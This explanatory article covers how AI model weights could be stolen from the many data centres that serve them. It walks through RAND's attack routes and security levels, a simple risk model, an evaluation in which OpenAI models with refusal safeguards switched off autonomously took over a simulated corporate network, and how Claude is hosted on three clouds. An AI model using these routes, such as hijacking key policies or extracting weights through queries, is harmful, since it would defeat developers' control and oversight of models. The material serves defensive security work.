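# Weight exfiltration: how copying AI model weights to many data centres makes them easier to steal, and what protects them

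## Model weights and why one model exists in many copies

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the model processes an enormous quantity of text while software repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly, until the model predicts the text well. After that, the weights stay fixed. To answer a request, a computer converts the request into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one layer after another, and converts the result back into words. Using a finished model this way is called inference.

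Weight exfiltration is the copying of a model's weights, without permission, out of the systems meant to hold them. AI companies create this risk when they sell access to a model, because they put copies of its weights in many sites. A site is one data centre, or one separately run part of it, and it often belongs to a host, another company that owns or runs the machines. Each site has its own servers, administrator accounts, maintenance staff, suppliers and network connections, so each adds to the attack surface, which is all the points through which an attacker could reach the weights. It is harder to say how fast the risk of theft grows with the number of sites, because some of the ways in are the same however many sites there are.

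### Why a copied file is a copied model

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, singles out the weights for protection because everything expensive about a model ends up in them. A rival who wanted to rebuild them would need the training data, the computing power and the developer's improvements in method. By RAND's count, a thief who has the file needs only enough computing power for inference and the model's architecture, the arrangement of layers and operations that use the weights. The architecture is a small piece of information that many employees know, and an attacker might work it out from the structure of the weights themselves.

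RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It compared this with reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. These figures are from 2024, and prices have changed since, but no plausible change would close a gap that large.

The thief would need a large computer. Just loading a 1,000 GB model takes at least 22 graphics cards with 46 GB of memory each, a common size in data centres. That rules out most hobbyists, but not a company, a government, or a criminal group with money to rent servers.

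An owner whose weights are stolen loses control of the model as well as exclusive use of it. A company that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a copy on someone else's machines. According to *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026), a study of how to protect weights in the memory of AI chips, the new holder can also retrain the copy for other purposes or sell access to it at negligible extra cost. The owner may not notice the theft, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

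The size of the file is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes each one takes up. Older scientific computing used four or eight bytes per number. AI data centres have moved to two bytes, and increasingly to one, because using fewer bytes saves memory, time and electricity (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST). The small model Qwen3-8B has about 8 billion parameters at two bytes each, and it took up 16.38 GB in the tests reported in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026).

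A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A 10 Gbit/s link, which is common in data centres, carries 10 billion bits a second, so a thief could copy the whole model in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes. This assumes that the thief has the full link and that nothing restricts the traffic. Limits on outgoing data can make the theft take much longer.

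Companies that keep their weights secret seldom publish file sizes, but models with downloadable weights show that the example is realistic. The French company Mistral released a trillion-parameter model, Mistral Large 4, in October 2026. For Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (Willison, 2025) gives a total of 958.52 GB. Its successor, Kimi K3, has 2.8 times as many parameters, but *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives only 1.56 TB. The file is relatively small because the weights are stored as four-bit numbers, which take half a byte each, plus some overhead, according to Moonshot AI's documentation, *Kimi K3*. Over the same link that file would take about 21 minutes. RAND counted the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since a terabyte is hard to move unnoticed, and expected the files to grow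 substantially. They have grown more slowly than the models, because the engineering that makes a model cheaper to run also shrinks its file, which makes it quicker to steal.

### Why companies make so many copies

While a model is in training, its weights change constantly and sit in a few clusters that the developer controls closely. Jain and colleagues write that once the model goes on sale, the weights stop changing and the developer copies them to machines that others own, where they stay for long periods.

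One model exists in many copies largely because of the limited supply of chips. Inference runs on accelerators, which are chips (mostly graphics processors) that do many multiplications at once, and a popular model needs more of them than its maker can find in one place. Companies therefore rent accelerators in the data centres of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and buy from several chip makers. In October 2025, OpenAI announced deals with Broadcom and AMD to supplement its Nvidia chips, according to elsiejang1's Substack post *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*. Weights that once ran on one kind of hardware now have to run on several, each with its own security design.

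Companies also keep copies of a model in many places to shorten the distance to users. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a server 10,000 kilometres away adds at least a tenth of a second to every exchange. That delay matters in a spoken conversation, though hardly at all for a long written answer, which takes many seconds to produce anyway. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, lists shorter delays among the reasons to place a model with hosts near the user.

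Some customers, including hospitals and public bodies, must by law or contract keep their data in a particular country or region. Guo and Tomlinson expect AI data centres to be able to report in detail on where data resides. Data-residency rules usually cover the customer's records, not the weights. But the customer's question and the weights must be on the same machine, so if the question may not leave the country, the weights must be copied there. In Mistral's announcement, the US contractor Booz Allen praised being able to run the new model for clients with strict residency requirements.

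The cloud companies also resell models. A business that already has an account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft can use a model through Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI or Azure's AI services without a separate contract, and Anthropic sells Claude through all three clouds. Arrangements were narrower in October 2023, when OpenAI wrote that it shared the weights of its unreleased models outside the company only with Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

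Finally, machines fail and demand rises and falls. *FlashBoot* (2026), a paper on loading weights quickly, names the occasions on which a service has to load a model again: when it first starts, when it wakes after an idle spell, when more users arrive and the scheduler adds another replica, and when a server dies and a replacement has to take over. So copies multiply inside a site as well as between sites. Even with recent techniques for faster loading, each server still receives and holds its own copy, as *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (2026) observes of earlier systems. (A model too big for one server lies in pieces across several, which then hold one copy between them.)

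All this conflicts with RAND's advice to centralise all copies on a limited number of systems with access controls and monitoring. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other protections, and a company cannot guard copies it has lost track of. A company can probably follow the advice for its master files and encryption keys. It can follow it only in part for the copies that serve customers, because every reason given above favours spreading those copies out. Some copies have also never been in a data centre. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says that developers sometimes still keep weights on their own research hardware and laptops, though the speaker expects the practice to decline.

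### The path of one copy

Encryption, which scrambles data so that only the holder of a key can read it, protects a copy of the weights at some stages but not others. Companies routinely encrypt data at rest (in storage) and in transit (travelling over a network), but encrypting it in use (while a processor is working on it) is harder.

When a model finishes training, its weights are unencrypted in the memory of the training cluster, and usually also in files that the training software saved along the way. The developer registers the finished version in a model registry, a catalogue of which versions exist and where their files are. This is a natural time to encrypt the weights for distribution, but an unencrypted original can remain afterwards. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this original may be easier to steal than any later copy, and for the most dangerous models they suggest destroying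 it once the encrypted version exists.

The encrypted file then goes over an encrypted connection to storage in each region where the company offers the model. This is normally object storage, the cloud's cheap bulk storage, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as having two basic operations, putting an object in and getting it out. With sound encryption, a thief who gets the file at this stage has a terabyte of unreadable data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore allow this storage to have weaker protection than the machines that will decrypt the weights.

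The security of the weights then depends on the key. Companies often keep keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that uses keys on request without revealing them. A well-made HSM prevents a thief from copying the key, but a thief with permission to request decryption doesn't need a copy.

When a server starts up, it fetches the weights from regional storage. On Huawei's CloudMatrix384, a large AI computing system, each server by default fetches the full model separately, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025). Huawei addresses this with a pool of memory that the servers share, which cuts the first load to about 320 seconds. The system then stores fewer copies of the weights, and more machines can reach each copy.

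The file may be stored on the server's own disk, normally encrypted, and is then read into main memory, where it usually becomes readable. It also tends to stay there, because the operating system keeps recently read files in spare memory to speed up later reads. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that reading Qwen3-8B from network storage ran at 34.7 MB a second when none of the file was in memory and at roughly 10 GB a second when it was already there, cutting the time from nearly eight minutes to under two seconds. If only the disk is encrypted, the copy kept in memory is unencrypted. If the file itself is encrypted, that copy stays encrypted, and a readable one appears only when the serving program decrypts it.

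The weights move, usually unencrypted, from main memory to the accelerator's memory, where they stay for as long as the service runs. The accelerator reads them again for every piece of text it produces. They have to be unencrypted at this point because the chip multiplies by their actual values. Mathematical methods for computing on encrypted numbers exist (homomorphic encryption is the best known), but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judge them too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

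The practical substitute is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor designed to keep its contents secret even from the machine's operator. The hardware provides an attestation, a signed statement of which hardware and software are running. The service that guards the key releases it only if the attestation shows that the software is what the model's owner approved. The weights stay encrypted on their way to the TEE and are readable inside it. Jain and colleagues point out that on Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, data in the accelerator's memory is unencrypted even in this protected mode, and the chip instead controls who can read it.

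Besides these barriers, companies keep an access log, which records who or what read the weights or requested their keys, when, and from which machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key service to decrypt weights, so that the owner can trace illicit uses. A log of key requests helps catch someone who requests a key, but not someone who reads the weights directly from a server's memory, since that involves no key request.

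### A simple model of added sites

Suppose that each site has the same chance p of a theft in a given year, and that what happens at one site has no bearing on the others. One site gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all n sites do so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one theft is what remains:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A single copy contains the whole model, so the risk that matters is theft from at least one site. If each site independently has a 1% chance of theft per year, the yearly risk is 1% with one site, 9.6% with ten and 39.5% with fifty. For n sites that each have a probability p of theft, the total risk is close to n times p when that product is small, so ten sites are nearly ten times as risky as one.

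Some routes to the weights, though, do not run through any particular site. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give an example in which an attacker takes over the administrator account that a model's owner holds with its cloud provider. The attacker can find the encrypted weights in storage, identify the key that unlocks them, change the key's policy to grant himself access, and decrypt. He has broken no encryption and entered no data centre, and the attack would go the same way with one site or fifty. If q is the yearly chance of a theft through such a shared weakness, the formula becomes:

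1 − (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

If the shared risk of theft is 5% and each site adds a risk of 0.1%, going from one site to fifty raises the total risk only from about 5.1% to 9.6%.

| Sites | Independent risk only (p = 1%) | With a shared risk (q = 5%, p = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 9.6% |

These percentages are made up for illustration and don't estimate the risk at any company. Different ones would give different results, but the comparison between n times p, the sites' combined contribution, and q, the shared weakness, applies to real cases too. As long as n times p is smaller than q, a company gains more by protecting its master credentials than by closing data centres. In the example, the two are about equal at fifty sites, and halving the shared risk would help as much as closing 26 of them.

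Some sites are riskier than others because they differ in age, chips, guards, local law and the competence of their operators. At the secure end of the range, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, though RAND expects their limited connectivity and fixed software to keep them out of general use. When sites differ, the formula multiplies a separate factor for each one, and a single bad site can account for most of the total risk. If 49 sites each have a 0.01% risk and one has a 5% risk, with no shared risk, the total is 5.5%. Closing the weak site reduces it to 0.5%. The Substack writer elsiejang1 holds that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre they run in. That is correct as a minimum for the total risk, but the other sites add to it.

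The sites are also not independent. They may run the same server software, buy from the same supplier or have the same administrators, so that one flaw exposes many of them at once. For a given risk per site, this lowers the overall chance of a theft. If fifty sites with a yearly risk of 1% each could only be breached together, the chance of a theft in the year would be 1%, rather than the 39.5% for independent sites, because the other 49 copies would give a thief no extra chance.

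The formula also leaves out how attackers behave. It assumes that each new site adds a separate chance of theft, which fits opportunists, such as a dishonest technician who happens to work there. But a state agency that has decided to steal one particular model will look over all the sites and choose the easiest, so a new site greatly improves its chances only if it is less secure than the existing ones.

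The shared risk can also grow with the number of sites. A new host may need its own staff accounts, connection to the key service and exceptions to the owner's rules, and each of these gives an attacker another way to reach a safeguard shared by all the copies.

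## RAND's 38 attack routes and which of them grow with more sites

A new site adds some ways of stealing a model and leaves others unchanged. The best-known list of these ways is in RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which Sella Nevo and five colleagues published in May 2024. (One of the five, Dan Lahav, came from Pattern Labs, which later wrote the design paper on confidential inference with Anthropic.) The report lists 38 routes to the weights, or "attack vectors", and sorts attackers into five classes and defences into five levels. People who work on AI security now commonly use these terms. A year after publication, Lisa Thiergart, the speaker in *Security*, assumed that most of her audience had read the report.

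### How the list came about

Nevo's team interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen worked for frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The rest were government security staff, industry security professionals, independent AI specialists and two experts on insiders (people whose jobs give them access to the systems that hold the weights). The team listed an attack route if it found a real case in which the route had worked. Without such a case, a route could still qualify if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several vouched for cases that had never become public.

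The experts then rated how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. A rating roughly represents the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with ordinary security. Success means making useful progress towards the weights, even if the attacker doesn't obtain them. Most experts commented on only a minority of the routes, and the published ratings are rounded estimates of where their opinions centred. The ratings are good enough for ranking routes, but too rough for calculating the yearly risk of theft.

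### Five classes of attacker and five security levels

Each security level (SL) is defined by the class of attacker it should stop. The levels are cumulative, so a system at SL3 also meets the requirements of SL1 and SL2.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Access control, an access log, encryption where practical |
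| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, keys in a key management system, tracking of copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Access only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, protection of data in use |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use |

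The number of independent layers of security also rises, from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. In 2024 RAND judged SL5 unachievable with the technology of the time. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state.

A security level describes a whole system, including every copy of the weights. Nevo and colleagues point out that different kinds of attack are separate ways to reach the same weights, so strength against one does not make up for weakness against another. For example, a company with excellent software security can still have its weights stolen from a poorly guarded data centre.

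### Which routes a new site adds to

The last column of this table shows which routes multiply as sites are added. RAND did not sort its routes this way. The column is an inference from RAND's descriptions, and another reader could reasonably classify a row or two differently.

| Category of attack | Routes | What another site adds |
|---|---|---|
| Physical access to systems | 7 | Much |
| Eavesdropping and access to isolated networks | 3 | Much |
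| Getting round the main security system | 3 | Much |
| Supply chain | 3 | Much for equipment and contractors, little for shared code |
| Recruiting or pressuring people | 5 | Much for local staff, little for the developer's staff |
| Stolen credentials | 4 | Much for local accounts, little for central ones |
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Little |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Little |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Little |

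By this count 13 routes grow with the number of sites, 13 hardly do, and 12 belong to categories that split.

Physical access is the clearest example of a category that grows with more sites. Each building has its own doors and guards, so each added site gives robbers another chance of finding lax security. In Chicago, robbers broke into a data facility, incapacitated the guard and took server equipment. It was the fourth break-in there in two years. The category also includes military takeover. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, the army sent armed soldiers into data centres across the country, which put companies at risk only if they had servers there.

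Eavesdropping also depends on being near the target. The CIA once picked up the sounds of an Egyptian cipher machine with microphones in an office below the embassy. Many experts think an attacker could never collect a whole model this way, because the file is too large for a channel that carries so little data. An encryption key is much smaller, so a site that handles keys is exposed even if a site that only stores encrypted files is not. Isolation from the internet is imperfect protection. One expert told the team that secret government networks, which are supposed to have no outside connection, accidentally communicate with the outside about 300 times a year.

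The third category that grows with more sites covers attackers who bypass the main defences. For example, a thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept records on 17.5 million people. For AI, Nevo and colleagues have in mind files left over from training and a researcher's temporary copy that nobody deleted. The category also includes wrong settings. Over 11% of the more than 20,000 data breaches that US government bodies have made public involved an organisation accidentally exposing information. Every site needs its own settings, although sites built from one template will share mistakes as well as strengths.

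Whether more sites make a supply-chain attack easier depends on what the supplier provides. Data centres need a lot of cooling, so a new site usually means new heating and ventilation contractors, as well as new deliveries of servers and cables. Attackers reached the payment data of the US retailer Target, and the financial details of 110 million customers, by first breaking into a heating and ventilation contractor. The open-source code in the serving software is the same at every site, so extra sites give an attacker who has corrupted it more places to use it but no other advantage.

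The routes that involve people divide in the same way. An attacker can recruit an insider, as Cuba did with Ana Montes, who spied inside US intelligence for well over a decade after recruiters noticed her opposition to US policy in Central America. A developer employs the same researchers whether it uses one site or fifty, and an attacker who recruits one of them may not care where the servers are. But each site needs technicians and guards, so adding sites gives attackers more people to recruit. Two of the five routes in this category target a company's leadership, through investors with leverage or executives who agree to give access. These routes grow with the number of host companies, so adding sites run by the same host doesn't increase them.

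Hackers broke into Dropbox in 2012 with stolen credentials, using an employee's password that had leaked from LinkedIn. Adding sites doesn't make a central administrator's password easier to steal, but each host's local administrators add accounts whose passwords can be stolen.

For the last three categories, distance hardly matters. The WannaCry malware infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries through software they all ran. Known flaws for which a fix exists are a partial exception, because the site that installs the fix last stays exposed longest. In 2011 attackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity. This exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians without the attackers entering a Google building. In an attack specific to AI, researchers recovered one component of the weights of several OpenAI models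 just by sending queries as an ordinary customer would, which works the same way whichever data centre handles the queries.

A count of routes doesn't measure risk, since one easy route can matter more than ten difficult ones. Some ratings are also more reliable than others. The experts largely agreed about digital attacks but disagreed widely about physical access, eavesdropping, supply chains and the recruitment of people, which make up most of the routes that multiply with sites. Specialists therefore have a fairly good idea of q, the shared risk in the earlier formula, but a much poorer one of p, the risk at each site. That is a reason to distrust confident claims that the next data centre will add a lot of risk or very little.

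The risk also depends on which country a site is in. The ratings mostly assume a foreign state working in secret, and Nevo and colleagues warn that companies will find it much harder to protect weights where intelligence services can use state power on their own soil. A local government can send police, compel employees or demand a key. The first site in a new country may therefore add more risk than five more sites in a country where the company already operates.

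### The advice to centralise and its price

RAND's advice to centralise copies on a few systems first appears at SL2, quite low on the scale, and SL3 tightens it to central management of all weight storage. Centralising gives attackers fewer systems to target, and other protections depend on it. A company can review every read of the weights if all reads go through a few systems, and it can make users go through a restrictive interface only if they can't reach another copy without one.

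The advice refers to systems, not buildings, and the report includes public online service and installation at a customer's own premises among the settings to be protected. Following it therefore doesn't require companies to serve the world from one data centre. Each added region still goes against the spirit of the advice, but if a company gave up a region, customers under data-residency rules would have to go elsewhere and distant ones would wait slightly longer.

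Using fewer sites also requires more spare chips. If a company with twenty sites of equal size wants to keep serving everyone when one fails, the other nineteen must each be able to take on about 5% more work. With three sites, the remaining two must each be able to take on 50% more, so the company needs 50% more accelerators than its normal workload requires. Few companies would leave that many scarce chips idle.

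Concentrating a service in fewer sites also makes each failure larger. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), a report for the US think tank New America, cites a 2021 failure of network equipment in a single Amazon cloud region that lasted five hours and cost Amazon $34 million in revenue. This argument for spreading out applies to outages and sabotage but not to theft, because a thief needs only one copy.

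Others would object that the number of sites is the wrong measure, because a large cloud company may guard a building far better than an AI developer could. RAND partly supports this view. Its physical security measure at SL1 is to use cloud providers' data centres, which it says gives organisations a variety of protections. Amazon or Google can spread the cost of guards and custom hardware over many customers, which a young AI company cannot. By that reasoning, a developer that moves its weights from its own server room to two cloud regions could reduce its risk despite adding a site.

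The argument is strong for fences and guards but weaker for anything that a cloud's customers share. SL1 is a standard for stopping amateurs, and the catalogue includes attacks on large suppliers. One of these, the SolarWinds operation, reached Microsoft, Intel and Cisco through software they had bought. A good host lowers the risk at each site but adds accounts that the developer does not control.

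The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some wanted to limit access to a number in the low tens, while others called so deep a cut unnecessary or unworkable. If each of twenty sites had ten administrators who could read the weights, the total would be 200, several times that limit. Nevo and colleagues suggest designing the interface so that a technician can restart a server or replace a disk without being able to read the weights stored on it. Where that separation works, new sites can add staff without adding many people who could steal the model. Its effectiveness depends on the hardware, and technicians at some sites may be able to get round it.

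### What later guidance added

RAND has since published *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide to security at every stage of an AI system's life. For weights in use, it recommends encryption, role-based access, and storage on secure servers instead of local devices. The full table of controls in its appendix adds guards and badges, separate network segments for the machines that process weights, and a central inventory of the models in production. None of the controls in that table limits the number of copies. An inventory helps a company track its copies but does not reduce their number, and the regular backups the table also recommends create more copies to guard. The guide suits companies that have already decided to serve models from many places, but it does not answer the question raised in 2024 of how many places are too many.

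Lee's New America report focuses on the data centres themselves and divides their protection into six layers: hardware, networks and storage, the model and its data, software, physical access, and geopolitics. For each layer it considers technical measures, company policy and national regulation. The geopolitical layer is the most useful addition to the 2024 catalogue. About half of the more than 2,500 data centres in the United States were in three areas in April 2024, but Lee describes new sites spreading elsewhere. Training sites are going to remote areas with plentiful power, inference sites are going near users, and some projects are going to countries with cheap land and energy, for instance in Southeast Asia, where Lee sees greater risk. The report draws on five interviews and more than a hundred published sources, so it is more useful as a survey of concerns than as new evidence of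 how often attacks succeed.

The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart leads with Phil Reiner, works on the top level. In May 2025 it had about 40 people from across the industry and aimed to give US AI companies the option of SL5 within three years. Thiergart estimated in *Security* that most frontier companies were then finishing SL2 or moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 and some much further behind. She based this on her own contact with the companies, which publish no such ratings. Her main recommendation was to make systems radically simpler, since complexity adds attack surface. She also listed as an open question whether a model at SL5 could serve users at all. RAND's 2026 design for highly secure inference sites gives a partial answer, which is that it could do so from purpose-built sites with little connection to the outside. Such sites are very different from the dozens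 of ordinary cloud regions that a service might use.

### Attacks at $168 each

The experts who rated attackers in 2024 treated them as human organisations with limited staff, skills and time. They placed state-backed groups in the fourth class partly because these groups can carry out more than a hundred operations a year. The ratings came with a warning that feasibility could change substantially.

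On 1 December 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, or cyber range, without human help. The range, Zero Energy, imitates a firm that does commercially sensitive research. Unlike earlier ranges, it contained no weakness that the designers had planted for the model to find, and security specialists had reviewed its design. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

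Progress had been quick. In April the AI Security Institute had run an easier test, a 32-step attack that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

The conditions in December favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. The network had automatic protection but no security team, human or AI, to notice an intrusion and respond (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). One standard Windows defence was off for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than the institute had intended, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The network was smaller than most real ones and had no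 cloud systems, which is where most copies of model weights are. The task was to gain control of a group of machines and did not include moving a terabyte out of a guarded data centre.

In other respects the test may understate the danger. The institute regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide might improve it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published a response the same day, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), telling organisations that the progress of such models "changes the risk calculus" for all of them.

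For the owner of a widely copied model, the price of an attack matters as much as the skill behind it. At $168 a run, one attempt at each of fifty sites would cost $8,400. A hundred attempts, the number per year that once distinguished a leading state-backed group, would cost $16,800. Real attempts against defended sites would no doubt cost more, perhaps many times more, but a state could easily afford them.

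AI attackers mainly strengthen the digital routes, most of which don't depend on the number of sites. They can't yet bribe a technician or carry a server out of a building. But they can easily check every site for a wrong setting or a late update, whereas a human team with limited time would have had to choose a few targets. More sites mean more of these weaknesses. The NCSC now wants organisations to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). An owner with fifty sites has to meet that deadline at each one, often through hosts that keep their own maintenance schedules.

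The main limit on a patient attacker is then the chance of getting caught. Suppose each attempt on a site has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of setting off an alarm that shuts the attacker out of that site for good. An attacker who can make only one attempt at each of ten sites has about a 10% chance of success. One who can keep trying at a single site has a 17% chance of succeeding before the first alarm. If the ten sites do not share alarms, he can move to the next site each time he is shut out, which raises his overall chance to 84%. If an alarm at any site shuts him out of all ten, his chance stays at 17%.

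These percentages are invented, and a shared alarm would rarely work so completely, because real attackers change their appearance and try again. Attempts on similar sites would also tend to fail for the same reasons, which lowers the 84%. Even so, when attempts take little effort, a warning system between sites is far more valuable than it was against human teams. An owner that runs all its own sites can build one, but an owner whose copies sit with several hosts depends on each host to notice an intrusion and quickly report it to a customer that may also be a competitor.

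## Claude in Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres

Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which all develop their own AI models. In November 2025 this arrangement led to a public argument over whether Anthropic could keep a promise it had made about the theft of its weights. Much of the argument depends on who runs the machines and where they are, and the companies' documentation covers some of this.

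### How the model reaches a cloud customer

Customers who use Claude through Bedrock send requests to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, and never receive the model, so AWS needs its own copy. According to AWS's *Data protection*, a page of the Bedrock manual, AWS keeps a "Model Deployment Account" for each developer in every region where Bedrock operates. (A region is a group of data centres in one area that a cloud company offers under a single name.) After a developer delivers a model, AWS makes a full copy of the developer's inference and training software in those accounts. The manual doesn't mention the weights, but the software can't answer requests without them, so it must have access to them.

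The Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts. Developers cannot enter them, so they cannot read customers' prompts, the model's answers or Bedrock's logs. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* states that Anthropic's staff have no access to the machines that run Claude there. In *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS describes its handling of customers' data as "zero operator access", with exceptions for particular models.

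A thief who steals an Anthropic employee's password cannot use it to enter the machines that serve Claude on Bedrock, so the copies of the weights there avoid a weakness that an owner's copies usually share. The thief might still reach the originals at Anthropic. But Anthropic can't monitor the copies on Bedrock either, so if someone at AWS read them, Anthropic would probably depend on AWS to notice and report it.

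Bedrock is one of six ways to buy Claude through the three clouds, and they differ in who operates the model.

| Service | Who operates the model | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS | AWS |
| Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | AWS, and sometimes others for older accounts |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed) | Google | Google |
| Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed) | Anthropic | Google |
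| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Azure" | Anthropic | Microsoft |
| Microsoft Foundry, "Hosted on Anthropic" | Anthropic | "Anthropic infrastructure" |

The last entry is ambiguous. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* states that the models run on infrastructure that Anthropic manages but AWS owns, so "Anthropic infrastructure" may include rented data centres. According to the same page, Claude Platform on AWS has a separate pool of capacity from Bedrock, so an AWS region could hold two sets of copies, one under Amazon's administrators and the other under Anthropic's.

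Google has a similar pair of services. It operates one itself, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*, and Anthropic runs the model on Google's machines in the other, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud*. Google Cloud recommends the Google-managed version to customers who want their data to stay within Google's boundary. The documentation for Google's and Microsoft's services covers where requests go and who operates the model, but it describes nothing as specific as Amazon's deployment accounts and doesn't specify which of the hosts' staff can reach the copies of the model.

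### Counting the regions

In November 2026 Anthropic listed 27 AWS regions for Claude on Bedrock, including Cape Town and São Paulo, but not all of them may hold the weights.

Ten of the 27 regions offer only global routing, which lets AWS send a request to any region that supports the model. AWS extended this option to Claude Sonnet 4 in September 2025 to handle bursts of traffic (*Amazon Bedrock now supports Global Cross-Region inference for Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4*, 2025). A customer who sends a request to Cape Town may get an answer computed in Oregon, so Cape Town need not hold a copy of the model. Another ten regions add routing within a wider area (the United States, Europe, Japan or Australia), which also doesn't tie the work to one place.

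Only seven regions let customers require that their requests be processed there: Northern Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland, Stockholm, Tokyo and Melbourne. These regions must be able to run Claude on their own. Each of the four wider areas contains at least one of them, so in principle these seven could serve the customers of all 27 regions. Going by the list, anywhere from seven to 27 regions could therefore hold copies of the weights.

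Google's numbers are even vaguer. In March 2026, Google Cloud's table of endpoints (the addresses to which customers send requests) for models from other companies listed 11 regions. Seven were in the United States, and the others were in Belgium, the Netherlands, Singapore and Taiwan. The table also covered Mistral's models, so Claude had at most 11 regions. By November, Google was offering single-region service only for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and earlier models. Customers of newer models choose between the United States, the European Union and the whole world, and Google Cloud warns that it may process a global request in any of its locations. Google could have made this change to its routing without removing any copies of the weights.

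A list of regions where customers can set up Claude may include regions that don't hold its weights. In March 2026, Microsoft let customers set up Claude from two regions, East US 2 and Sweden Central. The service was then a preview, and an earlier version of Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Claude ran on Anthropic's infrastructure during the preview, while Azure, Microsoft's cloud, handled access and billing. Neither region therefore needed to hold the weights. Microsoft later made Claude generally available with inference in Azure itself, and offered a choice between global and US processing. In July, InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic still listed European processing in Foundry as "Coming 2026". The current version of *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* includes only global and US processing, and doesn't list regions.

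Even an exact count of regions would not be enough to work out the number of sites. Each AWS region has at least three separate zones, each with one or more data centres, so the seven single-region locations contain at least 21 data centres. Claude may run in one data centre per region or in all of them. If Anthropic and AWS each run their own copies in the same building, the copies count as separate sites for security purposes because they have different administrators.

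Global routing could also raise or lower the number of copies. Because it lets a few regions serve everyone, a host could keep fewer copies, in line with RAND's advice to centralise. Amazon and Google both charge 10% more to keep requests in a chosen area, which gives customers a reason to accept global routing. But a host that wants to use spare chips wherever they are must first copy the weights there.

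### What Anthropic had promised

On 18 November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a partnership to offer Claude to Microsoft's customers. The same day, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025). The RSP, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable of causing harm.

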